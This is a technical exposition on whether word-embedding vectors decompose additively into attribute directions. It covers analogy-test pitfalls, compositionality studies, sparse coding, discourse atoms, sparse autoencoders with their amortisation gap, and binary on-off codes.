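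- man (1, −0.71, −0.45)
- woman (1, −0.71, 0.45)
- king (1, 0.71, −0.45)
- queen (1, 0.71, 0.45)

Now *king* minus *man* plus *woman* is exactly *queen*. The royal direction is longer than the female one because royalty has more effect on which words occur together.

A fourth coordinate, from the royal × female pattern, lets the embedding reproduce the table perfectly but makes the analogy fail. This coordinate is 0.32 for *man* and *queen* and −0.32 for *woman* and *king*, so *king* − *man* + *woman* gives about −0.95, while the actual value for *queen* is 0.32. The predicted point is then closer to *king* (1.10 away) than to *queen* (1.26 away).

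### Why the logarithm helps

Taking logarithms of the table removes the troublesome royal × female pattern. Its eigenvalue becomes exactly zero because 1.8 × 0.4 equals 1.2 × 0.6, so the logarithms cancel. The constant pattern gives every word the same coordinate, so only the royal and female patterns affect analogies.

In general, the logarithm of the table is a sum with one term per attribute, and with $d$ attributes it has at most $d+1$ patterns with nonzero eigenvalues. Each word's vector is then a fixed base plus a sum of attribute directions. Every analogy is exact, regardless of how strong the attributes are or whether some are rarer than others.

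Raw ratios can also produce good analogies, but only under narrow conditions. With eight attributes, there are 8 patterns for single attributes, with eigenvalues of $256s_k$, and 28 for pairs, with eigenvalues of $256s_js_k$. If the strengths $s_k$ are small and similar, all the single attributes come before any of the pairs, and an embedding with nine coordinates or fewer is nearly additive. But if two attributes have strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, their pair has a strength of 0.72 and comes before a third attribute with a strength of 0.3, so the embedding includes an interaction before it has all the attributes.

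In simulations with eight attributes, the logarithms gave 100% accuracy with eight or more coordinates, whatever the strengths. Korchinski and colleagues also built embeddings from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words, adding 0.01 to each ratio to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The logarithms again gave higher accuracy than the raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of coordinates grew.

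### Missing words, noise and deleted pairs

No real language has a word for every combination of attributes. To test whether this matters, Korchinski and colleagues simulated 12 attributes, which allow 4,096 words, and kept a random 15% of them. This removed more than 97% of the table, since an entry remains only if both of its words were kept. They also added noise, and analogies still worked very well with 12 or more coordinates. The theory requires only that the remaining words greatly outnumber the attributes.

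Random noise does little harm for a similar reason. An attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, whereas the largest eigenvalue of the noise grows only with the square root of that number. But using too many coordinates can be harmful, because those beyond the ones needed for the attributes contain noise. The model predicts that analogies break down at around $2^{d/2}/\sigma$ coordinates, where $d$ is the number of attributes and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the logarithms. For eight attributes and $\sigma=0.1$, that is about 160.

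The model also explains why analogies still held when Chiang and colleagues (2020) trained embeddings on text in which no sentence contained both words of a related pair, such as *king* and *queen* or *man* and *woman*. With eight attributes, the pairs that differ only in gender fill 256 of the table's 65,536 entries, or 0.4%. The gender direction comes mostly from the other entries, such as how often *king* and *queen* each occur near *actress* or *duke*. When Korchinski and colleagues set the corresponding entries in their Wikipedia table to zero, accuracy barely fell.

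### The independence premise

All of this assumes that each attribute changes a word's contexts by the same factors whatever other attributes the word has. Additivity then follows by algebra. Explaining why word vectors add up therefore requires explaining why attributes would act independently in text, which the model doesn't do.

If *gown* were 30 times as likely near *queen* as near *man*, instead of 20 times, the row for *queen* would contain an extra log(30/20), or 0.41, at that position. If such extra amounts are random in size and sign, they act as noise, and the vectors still add up approximately. But if many context words are particular to royal women, the extra amounts form a systematic pattern, and the vector for *queen* no longer equals the sum of its component vectors.

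Some of the basic model's assumptions can be relaxed without harm. For example, the model makes every word either male or female, which is wrong for *table*, so Korchinski and colleagues let attributes take a third, neutral value. Each attribute then gains a second pattern, which separates neutral words from the rest, but the contrast between male and female stays almost the same.

Words with several senses are a greater problem, which they leave to future work. The context probabilities of *bank* are an average over its senses, and the logarithm of an average isn't the average of the logarithms. Suppose the two senses are equally common, and a context word has a ratio of 16 for the financial sense and 1 for the river sense. The combined ratio is 8.5, with a natural logarithm of 2.14, whereas the two separate logarithms average 1.39 and sum to 2.77. So even if attributes add perfectly within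 each sense, they don't add in the same way for the word as a whole.

### What analogy tests measure

The usual evidence that real embeddings are additive comes from analogy questions of the form "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to what?", such as "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to what?" The standard method picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with $a^*-a+b$.

The early test set, from Mikolov and colleagues, has 19,544 questions. According to *Rehabilitation of Count-based Models for Word Vector Representations* (2014), 10,675 of them test grammar, such as plurals, superlatives and verb tenses. The other 8,869 concern places, such as capitals and their countries, or family relationships, such as *uncle* and *aunt*. Only an exact match counts as correct.

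Lee and colleagues report that GloVe scored 75% on early analogy tests but below 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark from Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka's *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (2016). Accuracy therefore depends heavily on which relations the test contains, so a single figure is weak evidence about additivity in general.

Even a high score may not reflect additivity, because the standard method excludes the three question words as answers. Suppose *dog* is at (0,0), *dogs* at (1,0), *cat* at (10,0) and *cats* at (10,1), with every other word much farther away. The two plural differences are perpendicular, so these words have no shared plural direction. For "*dog* is to *dogs* as *cat* is to what?", the method adds the first difference to *cat*, giving (10,0) + (1,0) = (11,0), and searches for the nearest word. That word is *cat*,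 but it is excluded, so the method returns the next nearest, *cats*, which counts as correct.

*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) proposes several baselines to detect this problem. One returns the nearest neighbour of $b$. Another returns a word similar to both $a^*$ and $b$. A third moves in the opposite direction and returns the word nearest to $b-(a^*-a)$. In the example, the first baseline returns *cats*, and so does the third, since (9,0) is just as close to *cats* as (11,0) is. If such baselines score nearly as well as the real method, the difference between $a$ and $a^*$ contributes little to the result.

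The inflation is likely to be worst for inflected forms, because a word and its plural are often close neighbours anyway. Excluding the question words can also hide failures. In the four-word model above, the fourth coordinate made *king* the closest answer, but the standard rules would exclude *king*, *man* and *woman* and accept *queen*, the only word left. Korchinski and colleagues avoid this by defining an accuracy measure that allows any word in the vocabulary as an answer.

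### Decomposing words with a known attribute table

A more direct test of additivity is to specify each word's attributes, fit a direction to each attribute and check how well the sums predict words left out of the fit. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding*, did this with 278 English words made of a root and several suffixes, such as *whimsically*. They took the words' 300-dimensional word2vec vectors as the rows of a table $U$. A second table, $A$, recorded with zeros and ones which of 45 roots and suffixes each word contains. They then solved

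$$AX\approx U,\qquad X=(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}U$$

This is the factorisation $X\approx WS$ from earlier, with words as rows and the codes already known. Only the directions are unknown, so ordinary least squares can find them. Learning the codes as well, without labels, is much harder.

For each word in turn, they fitted the directions to the other 277 words, added up the directions for the left-out word's root and suffixes, and compared the sum with that word's real vector. They then repeated this 100 times with the attribute rows shuffled, so that each word had another word's attributes. If the real attributes do better than all 100 shuffles, the result is significant at the 1% level.

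The real attributes gave better predictions than the shuffled ones on every measure, though the margin was not always large. The squared error was 38.85, against 44.06 for the best shuffle. The real vector was among the predicted vector's ten nearest neighbours 33% of the time, compared with at most 8% for the shuffles. The average cosine between the predicted and real vectors was 0.44. At that cosine, the predicted direction accounts for only about 19% of the real vector's squared length.

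In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) report similar figures for the same number of words, with an error of 39.85 against 43.91. They call the values low and conclude that the roots and suffixes leave out a fair amount of information.

The shuffling test can't show that suffixes in particular are additive. It scrambles the roots and suffixes together, so the real attributes could outperform the shuffled ones mainly because words with the same root have similar vectors. A test of suffixes alone would shuffle them among words and leave the roots in place.

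The 2025 paper also compares 15,342 word vectors with 81 suffixes using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of attributes and the weighted sum of coordinates that correlate most strongly. The correlations were well above those for shuffled data. This is evidence that suffixes can be read linearly from the vectors, but not that the vectors are additive.

Sentence embeddings gave better results, at least for simple sentences. In 2023, Guo and colleagues combined ten subjects, ten verbs and ten objects into 1,000 sentences such as "The cat sat on the mat" and embedded them with SBERT, a version of the language model BERT trained to produce sentence embeddings. The sum of the directions for a sentence's subject, verb and object had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with its real embedding and identified the right sentence 99.5% of the time. These sentences are nearly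 ideal for an additive model because they share one template and include every combination.

The 2025 experiments used 2,458 more natural sentences, in which people ask for things such as a film at a particular cinema. Each sentence has labels for three or four of 47 concepts, such as location or genre. Guo and colleagues averaged the vectors of sentences with the same labels and predicted each average from the others:

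| Embedding | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, shuffled | Right answer in top 5, real | Right answer in top 5, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| GPT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Llama has the highest cosine but the lowest retrieval score. Its sentence vectors all point in similar directions, so almost any prediction gets a high cosine, and even shuffled labels give 0.82. An untrained BERT model is a more extreme case, with a cosine of 0.9884 for the real labels and 0.9882 for the shuffled ones.

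Some of the paper's conclusions look weaker against these baselines. The paper says additivity increases with training, but the advantage of real over shuffled cosines was largest after 20,000 steps, at 14%, and was only 5% after 2 million. The paper also describes a sharp fall at SBERT's last layer, where the real cosine drops from 0.94 to 0.78. But the shuffled cosine drops further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the gap between them widens.

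### Relations that occur often in training

The amount of text about a relation also seems to matter. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 factual relations, such as a country and its capital, in three language models whose training data are public. For each relation, they looked for a single matrix $W$ and vector $b$ that take the model's hidden state for the subject (*France*) to its hidden state for the object (*Paris*):

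$$o\approx Ws+b$$

They estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples by measuring how small changes in $s$ affect the model's output. To test the map, they used it to edit a subject's hidden state and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended, for example from Miles Davis playing the trumpet to Miles Davis playing the guitar.

The success rate of these edits correlated strongly with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training text (r = 0.82), and less strongly with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) occurred overall. In OLMo-7B, relations averaging more than about 1,000 co-occurrences per subject-object pair had success rates above 90%. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, for which Merullo and colleagues had versions saved during training, this held regardless of how far training had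 progressed when a relation reached the threshold.

A model can know a relation without representing it in this linear form. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given five examples, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations occurred together about 21 times on average.

This is a weaker kind of linearity than additivity. An analogy requires the same difference for every pair, which is the special case where $W$ is the identity and the map only adds $b$. A general $W$ can also rotate, stretch or flatten the space. For example, it can send many different stars to one constellation, which adding a fixed vector can't do.

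The result is also a correlation, since Merullo and colleagues didn't retrain any model with more or fewer co-occurrences. It seems to conflict with the deletion experiments on static embeddings, where removing the direct co-occurrences of *king* and *queen* made little difference. The frequencies of individual words don't predict linearity as well as co-occurrences do, which counts against the explanation that frequent pairs are linear only because their words have plenty of other informative contexts. Language models may also learn facts such as capitals differently from the way static embeddings learn gender. Removing co-occurrences from a language model's training text would help decide between these explanations.

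### Which attributes add

The best candidates for additive attributes are inflection, gender and the relation between countries and capitals. An embedding that scores 75% on the early test set must get at least 54% of the grammatical questions right, even if it gets all the others right. Some of that success may come from excluding the question words from the possible answers, but Park and colleagues found shared directions with a different method. They compared the differences between word pairs in Llama 2's vectors for possible next words. According to Lee and colleagues, the relations for which this method found linear structure include gender, plurality, other word forms, translation and country–capital.

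These relations mostly pair each word with one other word, in a fixed order. Synonymy and antonymy don't have a fixed order, and *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) describes them as the hardest relations for analogy tests. If adding a vector $v$ to *hot* gives *cold*, adding $v$ to *cold* should give *hot*, which is possible only if $v$ is zero.

Part-whole relations have a different problem, because adding one "part of" vector to *car* can't give both *wheel* and *engine* unless those two words have the same vector. Park and colleagues found no shared direction for this relation.

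Suffixes such as *-ly* and *-ness* fall in between. A word's root and suffix together predict its vector better than chance but leave most of it unexplained.

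## Sparse decomposition into a few directions per word

Sparse decomposition represents each word vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has to learn both the directions and their coefficients from the vectors alone. The method is usually called sparse coding or dictionary learning, and it is older than word2vec. Olshausen and Field introduced it in the 1990s to break natural images into simple patterns, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that these patterns matched the activity of cells in the visual cortex surprisingly well.

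### The objective

For words with vectors $x_i$ and codes $s_i$, the method looks for the dictionary $W$ and the codes that make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_i\Big(\tfrac12\lVert x_i-Ws_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|s_{ij}|\Big),\qquad \lVert w_j\rVert\le 1$$

The first term is half the squared distance between a word's vector and its reconstruction. The second adds up the absolute values of the word's coefficients and multiplies the sum by a penalty weight $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. If the length of each direction $w_j$ were not limited, the software could double every direction and halve every coefficient, which would halve the second term without changing the reconstruction.

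The sum of absolute values is a substitute for penalising the number of non-zero coefficients, which would be a more direct way to keep that number small. The substitute is used because it can be minimised efficiently, whereas finding the best code under the direct penalty is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in general.

The toy vocabulary shows what the penalty does. Subtracting *man* from each word removes the shared base and leaves *king* at (2,1), *woman* at (−1,2) and *queen* at (1,3). Scaled to length 1, the royal direction is (0.89, 0.45) and the female direction is (−0.45, 0.89). *King* has a coefficient of 2.24 on the royal direction and 0 on the female direction, while *queen* has 2.24 on both.

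Because these two directions are perpendicular, we can find each coefficient separately. If $c$ is the dot product of the word's vector with a direction, the best coefficient $s$ minimises $\tfrac12(c-s)^2+\lambda|s|$, and the solution is

$$s=\begin{cases}c-\lambda & \text{if } c>\lambda\\ 0 & \text{if } |c|\le\lambda\\ c+\lambda & \text{if } c<-\lambda\end{cases}$$

With a penalty of 0.5, the royal coefficient of *king* shrinks from 2.24 to 1.74, and the reconstruction is (1.55, 0.78) instead of (2, 1). This shrinkage is a side effect of the penalty, which lowers every active coefficient, including those that belong in the code. Some papers leave out the ½ in front of the squared error, in which case the same penalty shrinks the coefficient only to 1.99.

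The middle line of the solution produces the exact zeros. Suppose noise gives some word a dot product of 0.3 with the female direction. Raising its coefficient from zero reduces the error term by at most 0.3 per unit but increases the penalty by 0.5 per unit, so the best value is exactly zero. A squared penalty, $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$, has zero slope at zero, so a small increase in the coefficient reduces the error term by more than it adds in penalty. The best coefficient is then 0.3/1.5 = 0.2, which is smaller than 0.3 but not zero.

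Many versions also require every coefficient to be zero or positive. A code can then add directions but not subtract them, so it lists only what a word has, not what it lacks. Opposites therefore need two directions. If we measured the toy vocabulary from *queen* instead of *man*, *king* would be minus the female direction, and a non-negative code would need a separate male direction. The directions themselves can still have negative coordinates, as the female direction does.

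### Updating codes and dictionary in turn

Minimising over the dictionary and the codes at once is not a convex problem, so a search can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, even if a better one exists elsewhere. But if we hold one of them fixed, finding the other is convex. The standard algorithm therefore alternates:

1. Fill the dictionary with random directions.
2. Hold the dictionary fixed and find the best code for each word.
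3. Hold the codes fixed and adjust the directions to reduce the squared error, shortening any that have become longer than 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until little changes.

Step 2 needs only the formula above when the directions are perpendicular. In an overcomplete dictionary, some directions must overlap, so the best coefficient for one depends on the others, and the algorithm adjusts them in small steps. At each step, it subtracts the current reconstruction from the word's vector, takes the dot product of the remainder with each direction, and adds a fraction of that dot product to the direction's coefficient. It then moves every coefficient towards zero by the same fraction of $\lambda$, stopping at zero if the coefficient would cross it. *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* used an accelerated version called FISTA, which converged within 500 steps for each batch of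 100 word vectors. The dictionary was updated once after each batch, and repeating this 200,000 times took two to three hours on one graphics card.

In the toy vocabulary, the length limit prevents step 3 from undoing the shrinkage. With the coefficients fixed at 1.74, the squared error would be smallest if the royal direction had length 1.29, but the limit keeps it at 1.

The method can fail even when it has the right directions, as it does here if the base stays in the dictionary as a third direction. The intended code for *queen*, at (2,4), is 1.41 of base, 2.24 of royal and 2.24 of female, which sum to 5.89. But 3.77 of base and 1.49 of female also give (2,4) and sum to only 5.26, so the method prefers this code, which leaves out royalty. In two dimensions, two directions are enough to reach any point, so adding a third never lowers the penalty. Sparse decomposition can recover the right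 code only if a word has few active directions compared with the dimensions of the space.

### Sparse codes for word vectors

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces how the method spread from word vectors to language models. Murphy and colleagues (2012) developed an early version, non-negative sparse embedding, by applying non-negative sparse coding to vectors built from positive PMI values. The sparse vectors predicted human behaviour and brain scans about as well as dense vectors from a standard linear method, and people found the sparse vectors' coordinates much easier to interpret.

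In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui and colleagues applied the idea to already trained embeddings from four sources. They used two objectives. The first is the one above, with coefficients of either sign and a penalty on the length of the directions instead of a fixed limit. The second also requires non-negative coefficients. Because ordinary gradient descent doesn't reach exact zeros in a reasonable time, they kept a running average of the slope of the squared error for each coefficient and set the coefficient to zero whenever that average was no larger than $\lambda$. This is the same comparison as in the toy example.

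They also made on-off codes by replacing every non-zero coefficient in the non-negative codes with 1. Solving for on-off codes directly was intractable because it would have meant choosing about 100 million zeros and ones, one for each pairing of 100,000 words with 1,000 directions.

The table gives the size of each dictionary, the share of zero coefficients in the codes from the first objective, and the average score on seven tests. One test compares the similarity of word vectors with human ratings, reported as a correlation times 100. The other six measure a classifier's accuracy on film reviews, question types, three pairs of newsgroup topics, and the structure of phrases such as *blood pressure medicine*.

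| Original vectors | Dimensions | Directions | Zeros | Score, original | Score, sparse | Score, on-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 91% | 76.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 3,000 | 92% | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| Global Context | 50 | 500 | 98% | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 93% | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 |

On average, the sparse codes scored 4.2 points higher than the original vectors, and the on-off codes scored 4.8 points higher. The gains came from the classification tests. On word similarity, the sparse codes scored slightly worse than the original skip-gram vectors (41.7 against 43.6) and the multilingual ones (28.1 against 28.7).

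It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from sparsity, because the new codes are also 10 to 20 times longer than the original vectors, which gives a classifier more features. Faruqui and colleagues tried two simpler ways of making the vectors discrete without lengthening them. One set positive coordinates to 1 and the rest to 0. Both averaged lower than the original vectors (69.0 and 69.8 against 71.0). Length alone doesn't explain all of the improvement either, since the GloVe scores stopped improving beyond ten times the original length.

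When Faruqui and colleagues tuned the penalty and the dictionary size on a separate word-similarity test, they also required at least 90% of the coefficients to be zero. Even when 91% of 3,000 coefficients are zero, each word has an average of 270 active directions, almost as many as the 300 coordinates of the original vector. That is too many to read as a short list of attributes. The codes for the 50-dimensional vectors average only about ten active directions, but the number varies greatly between words. The three animal words that the paper plots have 102 active directions in common.

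### Discourse atoms

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, enforced sparsity by allowing each word at most five non-zero coefficients. They minimised the squared error within that limit using k-SVD, an alternating algorithm. From 300-dimensional vectors trained on 3 billion words of Wikipedia, they obtained about 2,000 directions, which they named "atoms of discourse" because each seems to correspond to a topic of conversation. The words nearest to one atom include *membrane*, *mitochondria* and *cytosol*, and those nearest to another include *orchestra*, *philharmonic* and *conductor*. The method would reduce to a form of clustering if each word were limited to one atom, and allowing five lets the clusters overlap.

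They chose both numbers by experiment. When they ran the algorithm several times from different random starts, many of the atoms recurred, and merging the duplicates again left about 2,000. With more than five atoms in a word's code, some coefficients become too small to distinguish from noise. This is because the atoms in a code tend to be quite different from each other, so the squares of the coefficients can't add up to much more than the squared length of the word's vector.

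The atoms often separate the senses of an ambiguous word. The five for *tie* have these among their nearest words:

- *trousers*, *blouse*, *waistcoat*
- *season*, *teams*, *league*
- *scoreline*, *goalless*, *equaliser*
- *wires*, *cables*, *wiring*
- *operatic*, *soprano*, *mezzo*

The first four are plausible, but the opera atom is a mistake. Arora and colleagues say the last atom or two are often wrong. They also found that most coefficients were non-negative without being constrained to be, probably because a word's contexts depend on the topics people are discussing rather than on absent topics.

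Their explanation uses a modified version of the random-walk theory of text, under which the vector of an ambiguous word is the average of the vectors its senses would have as separate words, weighted by how often each sense occurs. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into invented words with two senses, retrained the embedding, and compared the new vectors with the predicted averages. For GloVe, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with ten or 1,000 merged pairs, and still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, when invented words made up about 90% of the vocabulary. The match is only approximate even with ten pairs, where the average squared error was 29% of the predicted vector's squared length.

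If the weights follow frequency, rare senses have small coefficients and are the first to disappear. Suppose *king* and *woman* were spelled the same, and four-fifths of the uses meant *king*. Measured from *man*, the shared vector would be 0.8 × (2,1) + 0.2 × (−1,2) = (1.4, 1.2), with coefficients of 1.79 on royal and 0.45 on female. A penalty of 0.5 would reduce the first to 1.29 and remove the second. A limit on the number of atoms doesn't shrink coefficients this way, but it can still exclude a rare sense if others fill all five places.

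Arora and colleagues also tested the atoms on 200 ambiguous words. For each word, their program had to pick the true senses out of 20 candidates, each described by eight related words. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, similar to the results for non-native English speakers. The program also used the word's own vector, so the test doesn't measure the atoms alone. WordNet has far more word senses than the 2,000 atoms could distinguish.

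### Word factors

Zhang and colleagues returned to the sparsity penalty. They argued that words differ in the number and strength of their components, which rules out both a fixed number of components per word and on-off coefficients. From 300-dimensional vectors, they learned 1,000 directions, or "word factors", using non-negative coefficients and a penalty of 0.5. The main factors for *apple* were technology, fruit, dessert and organism. Zhang and colleagues could not identify a meaning for just under 10% of the factors, some of which seemed to group words only by frequency.

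The codes can also reveal quirks of the training data and the embedding method. In GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl, *king* has a strong bedding factor, presumably because of king-size beds. The factor is missing from vectors trained on Wikipedia, where *king* occurs near the top royal words more than 30 times as often as near the top bedding words. In fastText, an embedding method that builds word vectors partly from fragments of spelling, *sing* has an unusually strong present-tense factor because it contains *ing*.

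Each of the 14 categories in the standard analogy test had a few matching factors, such as "female" or "superlative". Zhang and colleagues then used other factors to write new analogy questions. A factor for ideologies gave pairs such as *liberal* and *liberalism*, one for professions gave *poem* and *poet*, and a third gave adjectives and verbs such as *marginal* and *marginalize*. The usual vector arithmetic on GloVe embeddings solved 82% of the ideology questions but only 36% of the profession questions and 24% of the adjective-verb questions. So even when the words with the strongest coefficients for a factor clearly have something in common, the differences between word pairs may not be similar enough for an analogy to work.

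They also used the factors to filter answers. For a question about gender, for example, the answer had to have a stronger "female" component than the male words in that category of questions. This raised GloVe's accuracy from 72.7% to 78.0% on the standard test and from 59.6% to 67.2% on the new questions. The comparison is uneven because the filter uses information that the ordinary method lacks about which relation each category tests and which words belong on each side. Still, the improvement is evidence that the factors track these relations.

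### Sparse autoencoders

Solving for each code separately is practical for a vocabulary, because a word needs only one code. Language models produce a new hidden state for every token they process, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives this as the reason why the older approach doesn't scale to them. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a formula that it learns during training:

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}(Vx+b),\qquad \hat x=Ws+d$$

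Here $V$ and $b$ are the encoder's weights and constants, ReLU sets negative results to zero, and $d$ is a constant vector added to the reconstruction. Training minimises the same combination of squared error and penalty, but adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together by gradient descent. After training, the encoder computes a code in a single pass.

When the directions are perpendicular and the coefficients are non-negative, this shortcut gives the same coefficients as the full search. For example, if the rows of $V$ are the toy vocabulary's two directions and both constants in $b$ are −0.5, the encoder computes 2.24 − 0.5 = 1.74 for the royal coefficient of *king*. For the female coefficient, it computes 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0.

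Researchers used sparse autoencoders on word vectors before they used them on large language models. According to Klindt and colleagues, Subramanian and colleagues (2017) trained one on GloVe and word2vec vectors, keeping only a fixed number of hidden units active. *xSense* (2018) used the same design and pointed out that the decoder's directions serve as discourse atoms. Yun and colleagues (2021) then applied ordinary sparse coding to the hidden states of all BERT's layers. Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a small language model, and Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained one on a large commercial model. Gao and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million hidden units on GPT-4.

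The basic model has changed little since. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents sparse autoencoders as classical sparse coding applied to hidden states, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the two equations above. The main differences between current designs are in how the encoder produces zeros. *Priors in Time* (2025) lists four common types:

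| Type | Which coefficients stay active |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Those above zero |
| TopK | The $k$ largest for each input |
| BatchTopK | The largest across a batch of inputs, so the number per input can vary |
| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold, which keep their full value |

TopK restores the strict limit on the number of directions per word that Arora and colleagues used. JumpReLU addresses the shrinkage, which researchers rediscovered in sparse autoencoders and called "feature suppression". With a threshold of 0.5, JumpReLU would leave the royal coefficient of *king* at 2.24.

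### The amortisation gap

When directions overlap, the encoder may not find the best code with one weighted sum and a cut-off. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones. The name comes from statistics, where "amortised" methods do the work of finding solutions once, during training, instead of repeating it for each input.

A small example shows why the gap exists. It has three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each word uses at most two of them, with positive strengths. Every point has exactly one code, because it lies either on one of the directions or between two neighbouring ones. Each direction is active throughout the two sectors it borders, which together cover 240 degrees. But an encoder that computes each strength as a weighted sum with a cut-off can make it positive only on one side of a straight line,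 and no straight line separates a 240-degree region from the remaining 120 degrees. The encoder will get some codes wrong even if it is built from the exact directions. This problem would not arise if each word used only one direction.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove more generally that if there are more directions than dimensions and words can use two or more at once, a sparse autoencoder with this kind of encoder can't recover every sparse code, even where compressed sensing guarantees that some method can. The theorem covers all possible combinations of active directions, so it doesn't rule out good results on the combinations that actually occur. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap closes only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well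 enough.

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated vectors from 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, with three active in each vector. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, full sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than a sparse autoencoder, measured by correlation with the true coefficients, and learned directions that were about 10% better. Adding a layer to the encoder improved the directions by a similar amount but hardly improved the codes.

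O'Neill and colleagues also trained all three methods on a layer of GPT-2, using 406 million tokens and a dictionary of 16,896 directions for 768 dimensions. The ordinary sparse autoencoder used about 36 directions per token. To compare how interpretable the directions were, one copy of GPT-4o described each direction and another used the description to predict which new examples would activate it. The median prediction score was about 0.6 for both the sparse autoencoder and sparse coding, and 0.83 for the autoencoder with the extra encoder layer. So full sparse coding did better than the sparse autoencoder on artificial data but not on GPT-2. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they hadn't tuned sparse coding well enough for data on that scale, and they don't explain why the extra layer helped so much.

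Newer evidence suggests that the dictionary is the bigger problem. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) kept the directions from trained sparse autoencoders but replaced the encoder with a full search for each input. It reports that this barely improved recovery, because a better search can't make up for wrong directions. With 5,000 hidden attributes, conventional dictionary learning did no better, and its directions had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

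The two sets of results are compatible. O'Neill and colleagues also found that a full search gave the best codes when they supplied the true dictionary, but made little difference when the sparse autoencoder had learned its own. One likely reason is that training fits the directions to whatever codes the encoder produces, so poor codes lead to poor directions, and replacing the encoder after training doesn't correct them.

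Sparse autoencoders are now the standard form of the method for language models, but a low training error doesn't show that they have found the right directions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the objective rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of a particular structure. If a researcher finds no direction for a grammatical distinction, the cause may be the choice of layer, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoder. The directions can also change between training runs, and Klindt and colleagues suggest that this may be partly due to poor encoding.

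### Which part of a sparse code is discrete

A sparse code combines a discrete choice of which directions are active with a continuous strength for each one. In the toy vocabulary, *king* uses royal and not female. Each strength can be any number, or any positive number if the coefficients are non-negative. The choice of directions can carry a lot of information. With a dictionary of 2,000 directions, there are about 265 trillion ways to choose five, more than enough to give every word its own set.

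But the line between active and inactive depends partly on the researcher's settings. In the example where *king* and *woman* had the same spelling, the female coefficient was 0.45 before any penalty. For the same word vector, a penalty of 0.5 makes it zero, while a penalty of 0.4 leaves it active at 0.05. Some algorithms don't produce exact zeros. In the GPT-2 experiment, the full search left no coefficient at exactly zero, so O'Neill and colleagues had to count those below 0.00001 as inactive.

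In experiments by Faruqui and colleagues, on-off codes, which discard the strengths, scored slightly higher on average than the sparse ones. This suggests that the set of active directions carried most of the information the classifiers used, although the comparison isn't exact because the two kinds of code were learned with different objectives. Discarding the strengths can still harm reconstruction. For example, replacing the coefficient of *king* with 1 turns (2,1) into (0.89, 0.45), which is less than half as long.

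The objective also does not push the coefficients of a direction towards a common value. *Largest* and *busiest* are equally superlative, but their coefficients on the superlative factor can differ, just as those of *hospital* and *care* can differ on the medical factor.

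## Binary decomposition into on-off attributes

Binary decomposition drops the strengths and keeps only the choice of directions. Every coefficient is either 0 or 1, so if *largest* and *busiest* are both superlative, the superlative direction adds exactly the same vector to each. The directions themselves can still contain any numbers. For a word with vector $x$ and $m$ possible attributes, the model is

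$$x\approx w_0+s_1w_1+\dots+s_mw_m,\qquad s_j\in\{0,1\}$$

where $w_0$ is a base that all the words share, as in the toy vocabulary.

### The corners of a cube

A code of $m$ zeros and ones is a corner of an $m$-dimensional cube, and the dictionary sends each corner to a point in the embedding space. Suppose the toy vocabulary also had a plural direction of (1,−1). *Men* would be at (2,0), *kings* at (4,1), *women* at (1,2) and *queens* at (3,3). If we plot all eight words and join each pair that differs in one attribute, we get a flat drawing of a cube. Its 12 edges form three groups of four, one per attribute, and the edges in a group are parallel and equally long.

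The faces of the cube become parallelograms. One of them has *man*, *king*, *queen* and *woman* at its corners, which is why the analogy between them works. The model predicts a parallelogram for any two attributes if the language has words for all four combinations. Binary decomposition is stricter than sparse decomposition. If *queen* were at (3, 4.5), a sparse code could represent it with a royal coefficient of 1.5, but a binary code would need another direction or leave an error.

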